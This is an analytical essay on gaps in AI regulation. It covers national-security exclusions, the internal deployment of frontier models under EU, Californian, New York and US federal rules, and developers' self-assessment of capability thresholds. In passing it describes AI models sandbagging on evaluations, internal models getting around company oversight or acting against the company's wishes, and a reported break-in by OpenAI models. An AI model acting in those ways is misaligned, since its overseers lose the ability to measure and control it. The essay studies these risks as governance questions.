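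There is still little evidence that governments abuse the exclusion. Prabu and Wisniak describe two governments that used national security to keep welfare algorithms secret, but both cases concerned access to information rather than the AI Act. Spain refused a 2018 request from the civil society group Civio for the source code of BOSCO, a system that decides who gets help with electricity bills. The Spanish Supreme Court ordered the code's release in 2025. Serbia, which is outside the EU, refused to give its equality commissioner access to an algorithm used in social services. These cases show that officials will cite national security on subjects far from espionage or defence. The lack of known cases under Article 2(3) is weak evidence that governments aren't abusing it, because nobody has to disclose when it is used.

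### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has its own AI treaty. Article 3(2) of its Framework Convention says that a party need not apply the treaty to activities "related to" protecting its national security interests. "Related to" is looser than the AI Act's "exclusively". A December 2023 draft covered only "essential" security interests, as Constantino and van der Linden note, but the negotiators dropped that word from the final text.

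Unlike the AI Act, the convention requires parties to conduct the excluded activities consistently with international law, including human rights law, and with respect for democratic institutions. This condition adds few new duties because it mostly refers to obligations that states already have. Its practical value comes from the European Convention on Human Rights, which has no general exclusion for national security. Someone harmed by a secret system could still bring a case under the European Convention, but would first have to find out about the system.

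### US agencies and their own determinations

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, sets US federal policy on agencies' use of AI. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, does not cover AI that is a component of a national security system. It refers agencies to other policies for those systems, such as the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons.

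Section 3552(b)(6) of Title 44 of the US Code defines a national security system mainly by its function. The definition covers systems used for intelligence, for cryptologic work related to national security and for the command of military forces, and equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. It also covers systems critical to military or intelligence missions, but not routine business software such as payroll. These categories give a reviewer more specific criteria to test than the phrase "national security purposes". However, a system also qualifies if the rules for classified information protect it at all times, and the executive branch decides what to classify.

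Outside national security, agencies also decide whether their AI uses are "high-impact". M-25-21 defines high-impact AI as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety, and requires testing, an impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and other safeguards for it. Some uses are presumed to be high-impact, including police use of biometric identification. An agency official can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the use does not meet the definition. The chief AI officer can reverse that decision at any time and must show it to OMB on request.

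The chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard for a high-impact system, but must find in writing that the safeguard would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, renew it every year and, where the law allows, publish a summary. It must also publish summaries of its "not high-impact" determinations.

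These rules require more paperwork than the AI Act's exclusion, but the government still makes the decision. The Office of Personnel Management's guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, states that agencies remain responsible for their own determinations. M-25-21 gives the public no rights, so a person who thinks an agency has misclassified a system cannot sue under it. Intelligence agencies do not have to follow its rules for high-impact AI.

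OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) shows that M-25-21 still governed federal reporting in 2026. Agencies listed 3,611 AI uses in the latest inventory, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which draws on OMB's data, counts 445 uses that agencies classed as high-impact and 110 that they presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not, a ratio of about four to one.

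Some of these decisions look reasonable. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the safeguards or stop using the systems. FedScoop reported in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* that, around that date, the Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. A general office assistant is probably not a principal basis for decisions about people's rights. The timing is still notable because reclassification removed the duties just as they fell due.

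Waivers were rare. FedScoop found one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Department of Energy had waived independent review for a document search tool. The department had classed the tool as not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver.

Agencies that accept the high-impact label do not necessarily provide the safeguards, and they have little reason to dispute the label if nobody enforces the duties that come with it. For about 71% of the 445 high-impact uses, the inventory does not show whether the agency had done the required testing or impact assessment, and only 16 have an established appeal process. AI Analytics cautions that a blank entry does not prove that an agency failed to do the work, and some agencies filed updates later. But the Department of Homeland Security, which uses a face-recognition app called Mobile Fortify in law enforcement operations, had not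 posted an update when FedScoop checked after the deadline.

### Secrecy and the checks compatible with it

Governments have a strong case for keeping some of these decisions from the public. If an intelligence service announces that it can recognise faces from a certain kind of camera, its targets can avoid those cameras. Even disclosing that it has claimed an exclusion may reveal an operation or a new capability. Each additional office that holds a list of secret systems is another place the list can leak from.

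National law may also already provide safeguards like those in the AI Act. Constantino and van der Linden cite a 2017 Dutch statute that requires the intelligence service AIVD to ensure that its data are accurate and complete and that its models are trustworthy. They suggest that these duties may match the AI Act's requirements for human oversight and reliability. They doubt that this is true of every member state, because some have been accused of serious misconduct in their intelligence services. Vogiatzoglou cites governments' use of the spyware Pegasus as a precedent.

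The need for secrecy justifies withholding details from the public, but it does not require giving the service itself the final say, because inspectors with security clearance can examine a system without publishing anything about it. The AI Act already uses this method for the police. When a police authority develops its own high-risk system, the technical documents stay on its premises, and only regulatory staff with the right clearance may see them. Intelligence services can accept similar inspections. In the Netherlands, the oversight committee CTIVD investigated the services' automated tools for searching open sources and published a summary in 2021. But inspectors would need a list of the systems for which a service has claimed the exclusion, and Article 2(3) does not require the service to keep one.

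Courts can hear secret evidence too. In Britain, security-cleared lawyers called special advocates can represent a person in closed hearings, though they usually cannot discuss the secret material with that person. In *ZZ*, a 2013 case about a man whom Britain had refused to admit, the Court of Justice held that the national court must be able to examine all the evidence and that the person must learn at least the essence of the reasons. This procedure lets a judge reject false security claims without disclosing real secrets. It works best when a government has acted openly against someone, as Britain had against ZZ, because people whom a camera has secretly identified rarely know they have a case.

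Governments could also publish the number of excluded systems without describing them. The US inventory similarly counts 24 uses, 15 of them NASA's, that agencies declined to detail, mostly because of legal limits or the risk of disclosure. If such a count rose from 15 to 150, a legislature would know to ask why, though the total could not show whether any single claim was justified. But the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which probably have the most to withhold, do not have to list their individual uses.

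## Internal use of AI models and the boundary of "deployment"

A company can keep an AI system from public view without invoking national security by using it only internally. Many AI rules apply only when a company "deploys" a model or places it on the market. Those rules cover an internal model only if one of these terms includes use solely by the company's own staff.

*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) defines internal deployment as a provider making a model or system available for use within its own organisation. Kwon and Casper also require the system to be doing work that benefits the organisation. This requirement separates internal deployment from development, when engineers are still building the system, and from testing, when they are measuring what it can do. Release begins when people outside the organisation get access.

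These stages overlap in practice, because a good way to test a model is to give it real work. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's account of using Claude Opus 4.6 before release. While still training the model, the company deployed several snapshots for "provisional internal use and evaluation", "with increasingly broad uptake as time went on". From that description, it is hard to tell when testing ended and deployment began.

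How long a company keeps a model internal before release varies. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. The research organisation METR estimated in early 2026 that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. A company might also keep a model internal indefinitely because it speeds up the company's research and gives it an advantage over competitors.

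### Why internal use matters

Companies usually train a public model to refuse dangerous requests and put filters around it. According to Kwon and Casper, researchers inside the company often use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. An internal system may also be able to read the company's private code, change experimental code and start training runs, none of which a customer's chatbot can do. Some employees can rewrite the system's instructions, so a malicious or careless employee could cause it to do harm.

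Lighter safeguards for internal use are partly reasonable, because the users are employees the company knows and there is little risk of misuse by the public. But even without customers, somebody could steal the model, an insider could abuse it, or the system could act against the company's wishes.

Companies also use their models to build the next ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described Claude as "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". Kwon and Casper argue that decisions about internal systems shape what the public gets and when. Such systems are also hard to inspect. If one AI system can call on others, edit the code they depend on and launch training runs, checking its inputs or outputs at a single point will miss much of the combined risk.

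When a released model misbehaves, users complain, researchers publish tests and journalists write about it, but an internal model has no outside users to notice its misbehavior. Toner (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, argues that rules tied to release dates miss internal use. Toner also notes that the public learned of a July 2026 break-in by OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, only because the companies involved chose to disclose it.

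### The EU AI Act on systems and models

It is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers internal deployment, and Pistillo treats the question as open. The answer depends on the distinction between models and systems, because the Act has different triggers for each. A model is the trained network. A system is one or more models combined with other components, such as an interface, tools and permission to use them.

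There is a fairly direct case that the Act covers AI systems used internally. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers that put AI systems into service in the EU. Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" as supplying a system for first use, either directly to a deployer or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". A company that gives its own staff in Paris a coding agent seems to fit that definition. The Act's definition of an AI system does not depend on whether the users are staff or customers.

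Pistillo finds two more ways the Act could apply to internal use. Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers located in the EU, and the Act defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority. Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU. An American laboratory could fall under this provision if it ran a research system in the US and sent the results to its staff in the EU.

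All of these routes require some connection with the EU, and it is unclear how much is enough. If a company's staff, system and results all stay in California, the Act does not cover its internal use. Even when the Act covers an internal tool as an AI system, the company may have few duties. The strictest requirements for systems apply to high-risk uses such as recruitment and policing, which would not usually include a tool that helps engineers write code. For the most capable AI, the duties on general-purpose models matter more, but the Act's text is less helpful on those.

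Article 2(1)(a) refers to "placing on the market" general-purpose models but not to putting them into service, so a company could reasonably conclude that a model it never offers to anyone is outside the Act. Article 3(63) supports that reading because its definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

One reply is that "placing on the market" is broader than it seems. Under the Act, it means first supplying a model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. An EU regulation on deforestation defines similar words to include use in a trader's own business. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models also list use for "internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market. But Pistillo concedes that this reading stretches the natural meaning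 of the phrase. It would also remove most of the difference between two terms that legislators kept separate.

Pistillo finds a second reply more persuasive. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" when its provider builds it into the provider's own system and puts that system into service. To help with research, a model needs computing power, access to code and tools for acting on its surroundings, and adding these makes it part of a system. The Act would then cover nearly every model in serious internal use. Kwon and Casper accept this argument.

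But the same recital contains an exception that Pistillo mentions only in a footnote. The duties on models do not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that sorts the company's old meeting notes would probably qualify. A model that writes training code for the next commercial product is a harder case. The company could argue that this use is inessential because engineers could write the code themselves, more slowly. That argument would be hard to defend at a company like Anthropic, where, Amodei said in 2025, AI generated about 90% of the code.

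The exception may not matter for the largest models, in which case it would mainly help companies with smaller ones. Recital 97 also provides that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, and the Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations.

The argument's weak point is that it depends on a recital. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, but a recital cannot override an article. Pistillo relies on this rule elsewhere to reject a looser research exemption that Recital 109 seems to offer. A company could use the same rule against Pistillo's own argument, since Article 2(1)(a) does not mention putting models into service and a recital cannot add it. A reasonable reply is that Recital 97 only explains what "placing on the market" means, but a court might not accept it.

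The Act's purpose suggests that it covers internal models. If it did not, the Act would apply to a company's internal systems built on weak, specialised models but not to those built on its most capable ones. Pistillo calls this an enforcement distortion. But legislators deliberately gave general-purpose models lighter duties than high-risk systems, so they may also have accepted a difference in scope.

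### The two research exclusions

Even if internal deployment is generally covered, Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a company specifically develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Frontier developers call much of their internal work research, so a broad reading of this clause could exempt much of it.

A model that both researchers and the legal department use would not meet the "sole" requirement. "Specifically developed" suggests that a company cannot claim the exclusion just by assigning a general-purpose model to a research team. But Pistillo points out that the clause refers to systems "or" models, so a company might build a dedicated research system around a general-purpose model and argue that the system qualifies even though the model does not.

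The Act does not define scientific research, but Recital 25 contrasts it with "product-oriented" research. To separate them, Pistillo borrows a similar distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research includes trying out a production process in a pilot plant or at full scale. From this, Pistillo draws two criteria, the scale of the work and its purpose.

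On these criteria, a "model organism" would probably count as scientific. Researchers deliberately train such a model to misbehave, for example by giving it a hidden objective, so they can study the misbehaviour in a controlled setting. Research to reverse-engineer a model's internal computations would often qualify too. Making training chips run more efficiently or fixing weaknesses in current products would be product-oriented.

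Neither criterion is very reliable. Scientific research can be enormous in scale, as the Large Hadron Collider shows, and nobody has proposed an AI equivalent of the limit of one tonne a year. EU data protection law interprets scientific research broadly, including technological development and privately funded work. Purpose is also hard to establish, because researchers may study a new learning method out of curiosity and their employer may build its next product on it within a year. Pistillo acknowledges these difficulties. The narrow reading of Article 2(6) is still better, because a broad reading would let almost any AI developer exclude its most powerful internal systems by pointing to the job titles of the people who use them.

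Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on a system or model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. A company might argue that a model it never releases stays in this phase permanently. Pistillo argues that the clause covers work *on* a model, not work done *with* it, and that the exclusion ends when the model is first deployed, whether internally or externally.

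This answer works only if internal use counts as putting into service, so Article 2(8) adds no independent support for coverage. It is also unclear in practice whether the exclusion covers every stage of building a model, from early planning to the final rounds of training. When engineers use one version of a model while they train the next, the exclusion could apply to the new version but not the old one.

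Even if the rules cover internal models, regulators might not learn much about them. Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies that sign must give regulators a safety framework, which describes their processes in general terms, and a more detailed report on each model. Kwon and Casper point out that the detailed report is tied to placing the model on the market, and they expect that for internal systems regulators will mainly receive the framework. That is hard to reconcile with their acceptance of the Recital 97 argument, because if building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, the detailed report should be due as well.

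### "Extensively internally" in California and New York

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in the 2025 rules. The rules' scope is unclear, they require checks at fixed moments although AI systems change continuously, and regulators cannot see which internal systems exist. California's and New York's laws are the most explicit about internal use, but each gap appears in them in some form.

ML Strategies, a consultancy, correctly reads both laws as applying even to frontier models that a company uses only internally. But the public sees little of the information the laws produce about this use. Large developers must describe in their published frameworks how they manage the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Incident reports must indicate whether internal use was involved, but these reports and the regular risk summaries go to state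 officials.

SB 53 does not define "extensively", which could refer to the number of users, the hours of use, the amount of computing power, the system's access to other systems or how heavily the company relies on its output. These measures can lead to very different conclusions. A model with twelve users who let it run hundreds of experiments overnight may matter more than an office assistant with 3,000 users. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not define the word either.

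The missing definition has limited consequences, though. The phrase determines when a developer must review its assessments and safeguards, but it does not appear in the duty to send summaries, so a company cannot avoid that duty by deciding that its internal use is modest. The duty to send summaries has a different weakness. The law requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the number of assessments depends largely on the developer's own framework, so a company whose framework requires few assessments will have little to summarise.

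Summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York's requirement matches California's except for a small difference in who decides the alternative schedule. In California the developer specifies it and informs the state in writing, while in New York the state office has to agree to it.

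A system that changes every day can change a lot in three months. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then spends February retraining it, connecting it to new tools and changing how staff use it. By March the system may be considerably more capable, although no single change looked important. Developers write their own criteria for when a model has changed enough to need a new disclosure. DLA Piper (2025) notes a similar gap in SB 53's rule on developers' frameworks, which requires them to publish any "material modification" but does not define the term.

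Later changes have made internal use more visible to officials but not to the public. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required public disclosure of internal risk assessments. Legislators replaced this with confidential summaries, one of several changes made to address opposition, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). California's Office of Emergency Services now receives these summaries through a channel described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. New York's 2026 amendment added the same kind of summaries.

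New York is better placed than California to settle what "extensively" means, because its new AI office can issue regulations to implement the law. The California Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" each year, but the statute does not require it to review "deploy" or "extensively". The public input form on the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists the same three terms.

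### Release labels

Companies also choose what to call a release. They may label a model experimental, a preview or less than a frontier model, which can suggest that the usual safety documents are not yet due.

Under the state laws, a model's label should make little difference, because coverage depends on training compute and the public report is due when a third party gets access. A model that anyone can use through a website is deployed even if it is labeled "experimental".

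Neither law counts giving a third party access to a model as deployment if the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. This sensibly lets a company send an unreleased model to outside safety testers without publishing a report first. But a company could also use the exclusion for a large public trial by describing it as evaluation, since it learns from how people use the model. That argument gets weaker as the trial grows, especially if users pay. Still, the developer is the first to decide what its primary purpose is, and neither law sets a maximum number of testers.

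A label has more effect on a model below the compute threshold, because the state laws require no report for it and publication depends on the company's own policy.

### AIREA and the circularity problem

AIREA, the US Senate bill, defines "deploy" as releasing a system or providing access to it outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deploying a system without complying does not apply to a model that stays inside the company. The bill's other main duty, to take part in the Energy Department's evaluation programme, applies to every covered developer, even one that has released nothing.

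The bill covers a developer that builds an advanced system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". Kwon and Casper think a system that automates a company's research arguably meets this condition. The company might reply that it has never offered the system for sale. That reply seems weak if the research serves products sold across the country, but the bill does not rule it out.

Kwon and Casper conclude that AIREA has no way to enforce its rules on purely internal systems. This goes slightly too far, since AIREA's fines also cover a failure to take part. But the circularity they identify remains, because the department can demand the facts that bring a company under the bill only from a company it already knows is covered. This problem is easy to overcome for a released product, since anyone can see that it exists and experts can estimate its size, but the first evidence of an internal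 system has to come from inside the company.

The problem is less severe with famous companies. Officials don't need a tip-off to suspect that OpenAI or Google has trained a very large model, and the department could write to every well-known developer. The problem is worse with a little-known company, or with a large firm in another industry that trains a model for its own use.

Even when the department knows about a company, it may not know about all of the company's models. It can demand code and model weights, but it has to know which system to ask about. New York's registration rule helps regulators identify companies. A large developer must file a statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, so even a company with no released products has to register. But the statement covers only the developer's owners, offices and contacts, so it doesn't help regulators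 identify models. New York opened registration in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Registration still depends on the company's self-assessment.

### Forty researchers and an unreleased model

Suppose a company with 4,000 employees and several billion dollars in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Forty researchers use it to design and run experiments for the company's next commercial model. Thirty-two of them work in San Francisco, five in New York and three in Paris. Engineers retrain the internal model every week, and the company does not intend to sell it.

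| Question | Who decides first | Who outside the company would know |
|---|---|---|
| EU: has the company put the system into service in the EU? | The company | Nobody, unless it notifies the Commission |
| EU: is the work scientific or product-oriented? | The company | Nobody without access to the research |
| California: is the internal use "extensive"? | The company | State officials, if a confidential summary describes the use |
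| New York: does the model operate partly in the state? | The company | The state office and the public would learn the company's name, but not that this model exists |
| AIREA: is the system for use in commerce? | The company | Nobody, until the Energy Department asks |

On Pistillo's reading, the three researchers in Paris are enough for the EU's rules to apply. They use the system in the EU, the company has built the model into that system, and the training compute is far above the threshold for heavier duties. The research exclusion should not apply because the work serves a commercial product. The company's better argument is that a model it retrains every week has never left development, but the researchers always have a working version to rely on while engineers prepare the next one.

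The company could also avoid the dispute by ending the Paris office's access to the internal model. If it kept the model's results out of Europe too, the Act would no longer apply to that model, though it would apply to the commercial model once that went on sale in the EU. If the company has signed the Code of Practice, its report on the commercial model must describe in general terms how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. Regulators might learn of the internal model from that report, long after the researchers began using it.

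Under California's law, the company owes no public report because all forty researchers are employees, so it has not deployed the model to a third party. The weekly retraining does not change this, since a "substantially modified" model needs a new report only when the company deploys it. Whether the use is extensive depends on how it is measured. The researchers are 1% of the staff, but they may be doing some of the company's most important work. A summary every three months would cover about thirteen versions of the model, and the law does not require the company to describe each one.

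New York's law adds the duty to register, because five people use the model there. If they moved to San Francisco and the company had no other frontier model in New York, the law would no longer apply. AIREA would not depend on where in the United States the researchers worked. It would give the government the deepest access of the four, including the model weights, but only after the government asked for it.

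Two changes to the facts show how much depends on the company's own records. In the first, the model begins just below the threshold, at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and each week's retraining adds 4 × 10²³. New York counts later training towards the total, so the model would cross the threshold after about six months, with no visible sign outside the company.

If the company had no products and lived on investors' money, its revenue would be below $500 million, and it would be exempt from the main duties in both states, including the framework and the summaries, however capable its model was. It would still have to report critical safety incidents. A revenue test spares small companies paperwork, but a laboratory may have little revenue because it keeps everything internal, which is also why it deserves attention. AIREA has no revenue test.

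### Why developers want research left outside

Developers have good reasons to resist rules that apply before release. Kwon and Casper accept that if a law defines research too narrowly, it will burden legitimate work and may discourage useful experiments. Researchers try many ideas that fail within days, and a filing for each would take far more effort than the information in it would justify. A company might also drop safety research that would sound alarming in a report to a regulator, such as training a deceptive model to study deception, to avoid having to explain it.

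Confidentiality is another concern. A company's training methods, tests and unreleased models are among its most valuable secrets. If it describes them to a government office, a competitor might obtain that information through a security breach or a public records request. The states have partly addressed this concern by restricting access to the summaries and exempting them from public records laws. Kwon and Casper add that regulators in other high-risk industries already verify confidential information without publishing it.

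They also argue that extending safeguards to internal use need not take much extra work, because developers already apply them to comparable released models. This argument is less convincing for helpful-only models, which researchers use because they lack some of those safeguards. Records and access controls would fit internal research better than requiring every model to refuse harmful requests.

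The case for leaving research unregulated is much stronger for a brief experiment than for a system that staff have relied on for months, but it is hard to write a rule that separates the two. Kwon and Casper discuss triggers based on what a system does, such as whether the company relies on its work, whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure or whether it runs with reduced safeguards. These triggers track the danger well, but the company would again decide whether it met them. A threshold for the total computing power spent on running a model would be easier to verify, but it would catch some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones that use little computing power.

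Legislators are still looking for ways to regulate models before release. According to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), a proposed second version of New York's law would give regulators more authority to examine how companies develop models. Toner suggests running companies' pre-release tests every few months on their best internal model. Such a rule would not need to define deployment, although the company would still decide which model was best.

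## How developers decide whether their models cross a capability threshold

Even when a developer accepts that a rule covers its model, the strictest safeguards usually depend on a further judgement about how dangerous the model is. The developer defines the danger levels in its own safety framework, tests its models against them and rates the results.

### From a written threshold to a published rating

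Developers follow broadly the same procedure, and OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons is typical. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has "High" capability if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before it releases the model. A "Critical" model, which could for example help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards when it published the framework, so a Critical rating required it to halt further development until it had.

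The company then chooses its tests. It cannot ask novices to build a weapon, so it measures related skills. Experts write questions about five stages of weapon development, from the first idea to release, including how to fix problems in the laboratory.

A model that has learned to refuse dangerous questions would score badly even if it knew the answers. The testers therefore use a version that almost never refuses, on its most powerful settings and with the best available supporting software. Researchers call this elicitation. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to draw out the model's abilities. A model might also deliberately underperform on tests, which is called sandbagging. If OpenAI cannot overcome sandbagging, its framework calls for a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

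Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI picks in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the danger level. A high score does not settle the rating, which also reflects "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. The company can order a deeper study, such as laboratory work. A group of senior staff reviews the evidence and can choose to consult outside experts, and an executive makes the final decision. For major releases, OpenAI publishes the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons, with redactions to protect trade secrets or safety.

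### Who decides at four companies

Like OpenAI's framework, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* name the officials who decide. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, refers only to "the appropriate governance function".

| Policy | Who assesses the model | Who decides | Who else inside can intervene |
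|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | In-house experts | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose approval is necessary if the case relies heavily on comparison with rivals |
| Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Staff, with outside experts as needed | An unnamed governance function | Not specified |
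| Meta, version 2 (April 2026) | Staff from several disciplines, with outside experts where appropriate | The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk | The board, through general oversight of compliance |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | The Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | The board, which can reverse a decision |

Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its framework as current on 2 December 2026. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced the current version of Meta's framework in April. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

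In all four arrangements, the developer assesses itself, and the internal checks are weaker than the titles suggest. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can decide without the group, so the group cannot block a release by delaying its advice. The group does, however, make the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. At Meta, the Director of Alignment and Risk works under the Chief AI Officer, so the director's agreement is not an independent check. At Google, outsiders cannot tell whether the people who accept the risk are also responsible for launching the product.

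Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, set up to protect the company's public mission, is the most unusual of these checks. But its trustees ordinarily learn of a decision only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made it.

### Loose wording and a free choice of tests

A developer can influence whether its model crosses a threshold by how it words that threshold, before it runs any tests. OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks covers a model that removes existing bottlenecks to larger operations, for instance by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this threshold vague and objects that AI could make human hackers far more effective before it automates their work. Somebody also has to decide how well defended a "reasonably hardened" target is before a test can settle whether a model meets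 the definition.

Wording that looks exact can be ambiguous too. In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a threshold that referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic (2026) later acknowledged that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. In April the company clarified that it meant the pace of progress.

The two readings give very different numbers. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so the effective scale of AI grows by a factor of 9 (3 × 3). Two normal years give a factor of 81 (9 × 9), so doubling the pace means growing by a factor of about 81 in a single year. If researchers instead become twice as productive, and this doubles progress in algorithms but not in computing power, the year's growth is a factor of 27 (3 × 9),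 or one and a half normal years of progress. A company in that position would have crossed the threshold on one reading but be well short of it on the other.

Developers also have discretion over which tests to use. Meta has no fixed set of evaluations and chooses them based on a model's abilities and the latest research. It has good reason to do this, because researchers keep developing better tests and the old ones become too easy for newer models. But Meta can then choose some tests after it has a rough idea of how the model performs.

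Anthropic documented an example in October 2024, when it reviewed its compliance with the first version of its policy. It had replaced the autonomy tasks that the policy specified without updating the policy, which on one reading it should have done. Some of its other evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic disclosed these lapses itself. It considered the replacement tasks a stronger test and thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models. It may well have been right on both points, but it was judging the importance of its own lapses.

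### Claude Opus 4.6 and the limits of testing

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, roughly the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If the model had crossed it, the company would have had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from models that pursue the wrong goals and explaining how it had reduced them.

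Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". In other words, the tests were no longer conclusive, and the rating depended on the judgment of Anthropic's employees.

Anthropic responded by making less depend on the rating. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It published the Opus 4.6 report along with its determination. Applying a safeguard regardless of an uncertain rating is sensible when the safeguard is a written analysis, but it would be much harder if the safeguard delayed a release or cost a great deal of money.

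Anthropic's broader risk report for February 2026 argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. METR examined that argument with access to some non-public material and found, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This finding appears in an updated version of the review, which METR wrote to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. The criticism suggests that Anthropic was more confident in its interpretation than its published evidence justified, though the conclusion could still be true.

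### The May 2025 footnote and other revisions

A developer can also change the rule. Anthropic's earlier policy required stronger protections, called ASL-3, for models that crossed certain thresholds, partly to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote about which thieves the security standard had to stop. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working secretly for a foreign government. The new footnote excluded any insider who was either sophisticated or state-compromised.

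Eight days later, on 22 May, Anthropic put the ASL-3 protections into effect for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic published the revision, which it described as minor, just before it had to meet the standard. The timing may be innocent, because a company preparing to apply a security standard learns which attackers it can realistically stop, and it should not promise more protection than it can provide. But the revision narrowed the standard, and an employee with legitimate access is one of the more obvious people to steal a model. The timing would also fit a company that could not meet the older wording, and outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's security would have met it.

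Anthropic's current policy would allow the same timing again, because the company can publish a new version on the day it takes effect. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Anthropic made larger revisions in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect two weeks after the Opus 4.6 determination. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. The current version omits the entry-level research threshold that Anthropic applied to Opus 4.6. It has a much higher threshold for automated research and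 a separate entry on misaligned AI systems that covers some of the same subject matter. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists further updates to the thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

Google sets "alert thresholds" to warn it before a model reaches a danger level. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google judges that the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the danger level, Google may update the threshold without changing its framework.

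Some revisions tighten a policy. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside review of its risk reports. Developers also need to be able to correct badly designed thresholds. But they usually discover a threshold's flaws when a model gets close to it, which is also when they gain most from loosening it.

### "Shown to have it" and "cannot rule it out"

A framework can require safeguards once the evidence shows that a model has a dangerous capability, or as soon as the developer cannot rule that capability out. These standards give different answers only when the evidence is borderline, in which case the second requires safeguards and the first does not.

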